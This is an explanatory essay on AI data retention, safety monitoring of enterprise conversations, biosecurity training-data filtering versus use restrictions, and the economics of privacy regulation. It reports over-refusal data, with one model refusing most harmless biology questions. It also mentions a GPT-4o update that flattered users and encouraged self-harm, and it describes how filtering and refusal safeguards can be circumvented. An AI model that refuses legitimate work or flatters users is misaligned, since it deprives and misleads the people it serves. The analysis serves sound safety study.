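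Part of the fear was that AI companies would train their models on customers' secrets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on such customers' data by default, though both collect metadata about how customers use their services. There is little public evidence that either company broke this promise. The June policy gave customers a better argument, because a supplier that had agreed to keep none of their data now required some retention for access to its best models. A court can also demand whatever data a company stores, as the ChatGPT case shows.

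Both companies responded by changing where conversations are stored. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls and automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. As an exception, the company keeps and reviews images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

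On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It also restored zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers until the system was ready. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, which they pay for, and encrypt them with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the conversations and sends the customer a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's staff then investigate. The system does not change how the model behaves.

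This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of monitoring while reducing what the AI company holds. A customer can check its own access logs to see when the scanner read its data. The customer must still trust Anthropic that no copy remains after the model has processed a request, a problem Apple's proof addresses. The conversations still exist, so a court could order a bank to produce them even if it could not get them from Anthropic.

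This arrangement also reduces safety somewhat. If the person misusing the model works on the customer's security team, the alert may go to that person. OpenAI's design partly addresses this, because OpenAI also receives a limited signal that it can use to decide whether to act. However, it cannot read the conversation to check whether the alert was a mistake.

A firm that wants more certainty can run an open model on its own machines. Forlini reports that this takes more expertise and may mean giving up the most advanced abilities. The firm also becomes responsible for its own security.

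The large customers got these changes within about three months because they could switch to another provider. A woman who connects her mailbox to a consumer assistant has much less bargaining power. Anthropic's June policy did not affect its consumer plans, because the company was already keeping those conversations.

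## Is it safer to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or to restrict its answers?

The clinic's message could harm one woman if the wrong company used it. A language model can also learn science that might help someone cause mass harm. Its developer can likewise either keep that knowledge out of the model or let the model learn it and restrict the answers. Most public research on this choice concerns biology, where making a vaccine and making a weapon require some of the same knowledge.

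Suppose a virologist at a public health laboratory and a man who wants to start an epidemic ask a model the same question. The acquisition rule here is training-data filtering: the developer removes chosen material from the training set so that the model does not learn it. If filtering works, neither person gets a useful answer. Use rules are meant to distinguish between the two. The developer can train the model to refuse certain questions, run classifiers that check each question and draft answer, verify who holds an account, and ban harmful uses in its terms of service.

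The size of the danger is uncertain. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall help with virology laboratory work, though they may have helped with some steps. Models have improved considerably since then. Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known kinds of biological weapon.

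### Filtering before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the most thorough public tests of filtering. They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested the models on public exam questions about biology that are harmless in themselves but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Their filter had two steps:

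1. A program searched each document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this check and stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those that were too close to the dangerous topics.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first step had flagged. This removed more than 8% of the documents, many of them harmless.

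They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test and showed no overall loss on subjects outside biology.

The researchers also trained the finished models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text, which a company might do for ordinary reasons, did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the best alternative to filtering.

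O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. They expect collecting suitable text would be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the harmless test materials alone cost over $200,000 to make. If so, filtering protects a model better when the removed material is also hard to get elsewhere.

Anthropic tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that this lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone would score 25%, so the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model did not get significantly worse at anything else they tested. But the unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so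 the result is little evidence of what filtering would do to a much more capable one.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter is hard to judge in advance. The classifier that performed best on invented test documents did not help when they added it as a second check on real training data. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than one trained without any filter. A developer may therefore learn that a filter has failed only after training the model.

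Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with attempts to make models polite or law-abiding by removing toxic text, which have sometimes made the models easier to misuse. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

### Larger models

Experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens, so an article about farming could stay in the training set without its sentence on disease. Their largest filtered model was so poor at medicine that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth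 of the training computation. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the computation to match the filtered one.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using real texts on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They think small models learn mostly general language skills, which filtering doesn't remove. Larger models get more of their ability in a subject from specialist texts, so they lose more when those texts are missing.

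Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with training in reverse on medical text, a method some developers use for unlearning. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial models, for which there is less public evidence about filtering. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found filtering ineffective in that model. The reason is hard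 to work out because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive".

Some secrecy is reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, because filtering gathers the most sensitive texts in one place. The safeguard creates a new data store, which needs its own rules on who may open it.

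### Restricting the data at its source

Specialised biology models learn from genetic sequences and proteins instead of ordinary text. The developers of two well-known models chose to leave out some of this data. They trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins. Both models do noticeably worse on tasks involving the missing viruses.

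Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering on protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But the effect did not last after further training on the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models did not readily learn about a missing family of viruses from other families.

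Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controls of this kind. They would sort new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Who may use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly everything in biology | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Registered users, with a log of access |
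| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people behave | Users with approval for a particular project, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes a virus more dangerous than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. This is an acquisition rule for an AI developer that wants to train on the data, but it works more like a use rule for an approved virologist, because she can analyse the data only for her stated project.

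Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) made the case for data controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed such controls in principle. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) compares the proposal to the rules for sensitive health records. The proposal contrasts with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific data sets to speed up research.

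### Objections from researchers

Scientists already have to request individuals' genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees can take months to decide. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, researchers have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of study, and researchers have almost no way to appeal. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines, an independent appeal and a new Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI would also be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use.

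Delays in getting data would matter most at the start of an epidemic. A University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues raises this problem in a blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. This exemption would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but in the first weeks virologists might mostly need data on the new virus's known relatives, which the exemption does not clearly cover.

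The proposal applies only to new data, because nobody can take back what laboratories have already published. This spares researchers much disruption, but AI developers can still use decades of older data. Jaime Yassif of NTI, an American security organisation, adds that nobody has settled how broad the controls must be, or whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough.

### Ways around a gap in the model's knowledge

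A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool can find such a paper by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That is true of a single page, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain them to someone without training. In the same test, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did stop models from using the supplied text. But no defence they tried withstood every combination of attacks.

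A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents, a few of which contained short French phrases. A filter can find a document that states a dangerous fact, but it will probably miss ten harmless documents that together imply it. PCAST made a similar point about combining sets of personal data.

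The filtered models fell further behind as they grew, which is some evidence against this worry, but none of them could reason nearly as well as the best models of late 2026. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

Filtering also removes knowledge that virologists may need to develop a test or a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing the sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user.

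Roland and colleagues add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into its module. The developer can then switch on the virology module for virologists and leave it off for everyone else. In their tests, the single model performed about as well as a set of separately filtered models, which took five times as much computation to train.

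The modules also helped when labels were missing. When only half the training data was labelled, a filtered model still became as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while a model with its modules switched off was only as good as one 60% of the way through. But Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on the largest models, and some harmful skills may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them.

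Both solutions require the developer to decide who is trustworthy, which filtering was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Refusals, classifiers and trusted users

Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER to measure how well models draw this line. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions in three groups. A model should refuse the most dangerous group for all general users, answer the middle group only for verified researchers, and answer the harmless group for everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests of commercial models by the organisation that developed the benchmark:

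| Model | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

In October, Claude would have refused to answer most of the harmless questions for the virologist. Grok answered nearly all of them, but by November it also answered about one in five risky questions. Some of the harmless questions were deliberately borderline, so these scores overstate how often Claude refuses ordinary biology questions.

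SecureBio traces the changes to the systems around the models, which the companies adjusted after release. The main practical advantage of a use rule is that companies can make such adjustments quickly. Anthropic could correct an overcautious safeguard within a week, whereas a developer that has filtered out too much has to retrain the model. But a company can loosen a safeguard just as quickly, and without regular outside tests its users might never find out.

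A company that checks accounts can give the virologist more access. In May 2026 OpenAI expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for specialised biology tools, with stricter user checks for riskier tools.

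A developer that monitors use can also discover people with real expertise. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, all blocked by Anthropic, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Filtering the training data might not have stopped them, since a trained scientist can fill many of the gaps in a model's knowledge. Gounder stresses that no law required Anthropic to act.

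### When the weights are public

All these use rules depend on the developer running the model. Once the weights are public, people can run their own copies, and the developer can't see their questions or check their accounts. It can supply classifiers with the model, but whoever runs a copy decides whether to use them. A usage policy still constrains a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not someone who wants to start an epidemic. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on its experiment, suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

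The developer also cannot correct a mistake in an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not roll back and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

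Filtering, by contrast, changes the weights, so every copy of the model has the same gaps. It slows down anyone trying to restore the missing knowledge but does not stop a group with enough data, skill and computing power. Open-weight models may match leading closed models within a few months, as Maiwald and colleagues note, so even strict rules on a closed model may give only temporary protection.

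### Which safeguard suits which system

For a closed model, the developer should probably rely mainly on use rules. It can give a verified virologist answers that it would refuse a stranger, watch for suspicious patterns and correct its mistakes. Filtering is still worthwhile for the small amount of material that hardly any legitimate user needs, and Marshall and colleagues recommend it for their most dangerous group. Filtering also limits the damage when someone gets past the refusals or steals the weights.

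The two safeguards can work together. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the version trained without medical tokens refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model. The version trained without whole medical documents did worse, and often refused ordinary questions too. A developer that plans to use both therefore has to choose its filtering method carefully.

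The developer of an open-weight model has to put most safeguards in place before release, because later changes won't reach every copy. It can filter the training data, add suppression during training, and test how well the result survives further training. If the model has modules for dangerous subjects, the developer can remove them from the published version. If the tests go badly, the safest choice is to keep the weights private.

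An agent with a search tool needs controls on what it retrieves and what it does with the results, regardless of what was in its training data. On a closed system, the developer can check both the pages the agent opens and the answers it writes. If the agent runs on published weights, only the websites and databases it visits can block it. This is a strong argument for restricting the most dangerous new data before anyone puts it online.

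## What does the economics of regulation say about choosing between the two?

Keeping dangerous pathogen data offline is like a safety rule on explosives because both apply before anyone is harmed. The alternative is to let people act and make them pay for any damage they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four factors that determine which approach works better. He was writing about accidents and pollution, but the factors apply fairly well to data.

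### Shavell's four factors

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If a factory's owner understands its solvents better than any inspector, liability lets the owner choose the cheapest precaution, whereas an inspector would have to guess. Similarly, a company tends to know better than a regulator what its data is worth and what protecting it would cost. But if PCAST was right that nobody can tell what data will reveal, the company can't foresee the harm either, and this argument for liability is much weaker.

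The choice also depends on whether the wrongdoer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found that parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too many risks and too little care. Suppose a data broker with $5 million in assets holds records on 10 million people, and a leak would cost each of them $20, or $200 million in total. If the chance of a leak is 3% a year, the expected harm is $6 million a year, but the broker's own expected loss is only $150,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. In a real case, Clearview could offer the people in its database only a stake in the company.

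The wrongdoer may also escape a lawsuit. Someone who pays more for insurance because of a leaked record will rarely learn why, and if she does, her loss may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

The last factor, administrative cost, usually favours liability. As Shavell (2012) points out, a regulator has to check whether people comply even when nothing goes wrong, while a court examines conduct only after harm has occurred. This advantage is smaller for data because proving misuse can be slow and expensive, as with the insurance quote in the mailbox case.

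Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that advance rules suit serious hazards to health or the environment. A large data store looks more like one of those hazards because it can harm many people a little, years later, in ways they cannot trace.

### Where acquisition and use rules fit

Lawmakers can make either acquisition rules or use rules apply before or after harm occurs, so the two don't correspond exactly to Shavell's safety rules and liability. Still, an acquisition rule usually applies before any harm, and people often discover a breach of a use rule only afterwards.

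| | Works in advance | Works through payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition rule | A statute listing which databases police software may copy | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| Use rule | A supervisor's approval before an FBI query about an American | Equifax's settlement over the sale of data on late payers |

Shavell's factors therefore weigh against relying on lawsuits to prevent misuse. They do not show that acquisition rules are better than use rules, because a use rule with approvals and audits also applies before harm occurs. Unlike an acquisition rule, however, a use rule needs someone to keep it working for as long as the store exists.

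A legislature can also combine regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a regulator sets imperfect standards because it doesn't know how dangerous each party is, while liability is too weak because some parties can't pay or never face a suit. Using both generally works better than using either alone.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. A company that cannot predict how much care the court will require may take too little or too much. A minimum standard set in advance can correct this. Because liability also gives the company a reason to take care, the standard should be lower than it would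 be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof, which needed one mild extra assumption.

For a data store, this suggests combining a moderate retention limit with liability for misuse. The limit could be looser than if it were people's only protection.

### When better protection leads to more collection

*Digital Privacy* (Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot, 2022) models a single online business that chooses how much of its users' activity to record and how much to spend on protecting that data. In the model, outsiders decide whether the stored data is worth the effort of obtaining it, and users spend less time on the service if they expect outsiders to harm them.

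Better protection deters outsiders, so users become more active and recording what they do becomes more profitable. Requiring better protection may therefore lead the business to collect more data.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the model, in which users gain nothing from the company's knowledge of them or from other people's use of the service. If the company records a share *x* of activity and its protection level is *C*, each user's activity is *C*/(*C* + *x*²). Suppose the company earns as much from a unit of recorded data as from a unit of activity. Its most profitable share to record is then √(1 + *C*) − 1. The table shows what happens if a regulator doubles protection from 1 to 2, where 1 is the level the company would choose by itself at a suitable cost of protection.

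| | Company's own choice | Protection doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity recorded | 41% | 73% |
| Each user's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Outsiders who exploit the data | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harm they do to each user | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Each user's net benefit from the service | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the changes matter. Fewer outsiders exploit the data, but each gets so much more of it that the total harm rises by a third.

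A minimum level of protection does not backfire for every company. A company that already records everything cannot respond by recording more, and one that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions may have been collecting less than its users would like. Fainmesser and colleagues find that the minimum is most likely to backfire for companies in between. They propose combining it with either a tax on the data a company stores or a fine proportional to the harm its users suffer. The tax is hard to design because it should depend on how much the data reveals, not on how much storage it takes up.

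In this model, "protection" means security against outsiders, so the result doesn't directly cover limits on what the company itself does with the data. A similar reaction to those limits seems plausible, though. If a strict use rule makes people trust a travel assistant, they may connect more accounts to it, and a later failure would then expose more data.

### Passing data to another company

Economists have also modelled what happens when one company passes data to another. In *Information Revelation and Privacy Protection* (Argenziano and Bonatti, 2020), a consumer buys from two companies in turn, and the second may see what she bought from the first. The second company uses this information to set the price and quality of its offer to her. If price matters most, an eager customer pays more, so she buys less from the first company to look less eager. If quality matters enough, the second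 company offers eager customers a better deal, and the consumer may benefit from the transfer.

Without regulation, the companies in this model always share consumers' data. Requiring them to tell consumers about the sharing may help or hurt consumers, because the companies then share whenever it raises their joint profits. Requiring consent always helps consumers. But banning companies from offering different terms to people who refuse makes consumers worse off, because companies stop proposing some useful transfers and consumers accept some harmful ones.

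Consent works less well if people already know how eager they are when a company asks for it. In a supplement to *Data Linkages and Privacy Regulation*, a later version of the work, Argenziano and Bonatti show that everyone may then refuse even a beneficial data transfer, because companies would assume the worst about anyone who agreed.

The consumer in that model is alone, so her consent affects nobody else. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) adds people whose data resembles hers. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that is worth either 3 or 1 to each customer. It charges a customer 3 if it thinks the chance that she values the policy at 3 is above one third, and 1 otherwise. For one woman it puts the chance at 5/16, so it charges her 1. A shop then reveals that a similar customer has expensive tastes. The insurer raises its estimate for the woman to 3/8 and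 charges her 3, although the shop has never dealt with her.

The same kind of disclosure lowers the price for other people, so a blanket ban on using the data would protect the first group at the expense of the second. Sun proposes letting each person veto the use of other people's records in setting her price, which does at least as well as either a ban or no rule. If a veto isn't feasible, the regulator can cap how much a disclosure reveals. The problem disappears if several identical insurers compete on price.

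Economic models reach different conclusions about banning the sale of data. *Data Trade and Consumer Privacy* (2024) finds that a ban reduces total welfare in markets where sellers would otherwise charge a high price that excludes some buyers. Acemoglu and colleagues, whom it cites, found that a ban can improve welfare, because people share too much when their data also reveals things about others. In simulations from *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), welfare is highest when the buyer of the data is liable for harm. This result fits the insurer case, because the insurer decides how to use the record.

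The case for limiting collection is stronger when people don't understand what they are giving up. Bisceglia, Bonatti and Scott Morton (2025), in *Regulating Privacy Policies on Digital Platforms*, find that hard caps on collection protect these users, though the caps may block trades in data that would benefit both sides. Abrardi and Cambini (2022), in *Carpe Data*, also find a role for caps when users are naive. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so assuming naive users is probably more realistic than assuming careful ones, as Argenziano and Bonatti's model does.

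Sun's result also assumes that the insurer obeys every veto. If the insurer sometimes disobeys, a use rule that would otherwise be the best choice can be a poor one.

### A small chance of failure every year

Suppose, for illustration, that a use rule has a 3% chance of failing in any year, through a leak, a change in the law or an employee who ignores it. The chance of at least one failure in *n* years is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 6% over 2 years, 26% over 10 and 46% over 20.

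If the mattress shop deletes each support chat after two years, the chance that a failure exposes any particular chat is 6%. The shop keeps receiving new chats, so the chance that its rule fails at some point in 20 years is still 46%. But a failure would expose two years of chats instead of up to twenty.

Deletion also costs the shop money. Suppose a chat is worth $1 to the shop in its first year, because it helps staff deal with returns, and 20% less each year after that. A failure costs the customer $20, and the shop then deletes the chat.

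| Shop keeps the chat for | Expected value | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.78 | $1.18 | +$0.59 |
| 3 years | $2.38 | $1.75 | +$0.63 |
| 10 years | $4.11 | $5.25 | −$1.14 |
| 20 years | $4.44 | $9.12 | −$4.69 |

Keeping the chat another year is worthwhile only if its value in that year exceeds the failure rate times the harm, which is 3% of $20, or 60 cents. The chat is worth 64 cents in its third year and 51 cents in its fourth, so the best time to delete it is after three years.

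At a failure rate of 1%, the shop should keep the chat for eight years. At 5%, the first year's expected harm equals the first year's value. Above that rate, the shop should not collect the chat at all, so an acquisition rule is better than a use rule with a well-chosen deletion date. If the shop would otherwise keep everything for 20 years, the acquisition rule becomes better at a much lower failure rate, about 1.3%.

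The size of the harm matters as much as the failure rate. If a failure cost the customer $200 because the chat mentioned an illness, the failure-rate limit for collecting that chat would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

The shop won't necessarily choose the best date to delete the chat by itself. If it expects to pay only $2 of the $20, for the reasons Shavell gave, it will keep the chat for 13 years instead of three. Liability could correct this in principle, but it depends on the customer finding out and suing, which a legal retention limit does not.

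Nobody knows the true failure rate of any real use rule, and a good record is weaker evidence of a low rate than one might expect. If the annual rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, 20 years without a failure raises the chance that it is 1% from 50% to only about 70%, even if every failure would have been detected.

The comparison also assumes that a ban on collection works perfectly. Companies sometimes collect data they have no right to, as Google did with its Street View cars and as Clearview did, and there may be no rule on how they use it.

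### Losses that nobody can reverse

A shop that decides not to keep chats can change its mind next year. In the example, waiting a year to learn whether the use rule works costs at most $1 per chat. If the shop collects the chats first and then discovers that the rule doesn't work, each customer may lose $20, and the shop can't get the leaked copies back. When the failure rate is uncertain, this is a reason to start with less data than the average figures would justify. The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights.

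This argument fails for records that nobody can gather later, such as a suspect's old phone records, because not collecting them is as irreversible as leaking them. Doctors can't go back for samples from the first patients in an epidemic, and a company that didn't log what its AI agent did on the day of an accident may never learn the cause.

Some of these records also keep their value. If a record is worth $1 every year instead of losing a fifth of its value annually, each additional year is worth more than the 60 cents of expected harm from a 3% annual failure rate. The holder should keep it indefinitely, despite the 46% chance of a failure within 20 years.

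Both conditions matter. No day's phone calls happen twice, so an agency that wants to keep everything could call any record irreplaceable. It should also have to show that the record will still be useful years later and that a smaller sample wouldn't be enough. A hospital studying an epidemic might need the samples and dates of infection for decades, but it could delete most patients' names much sooner.
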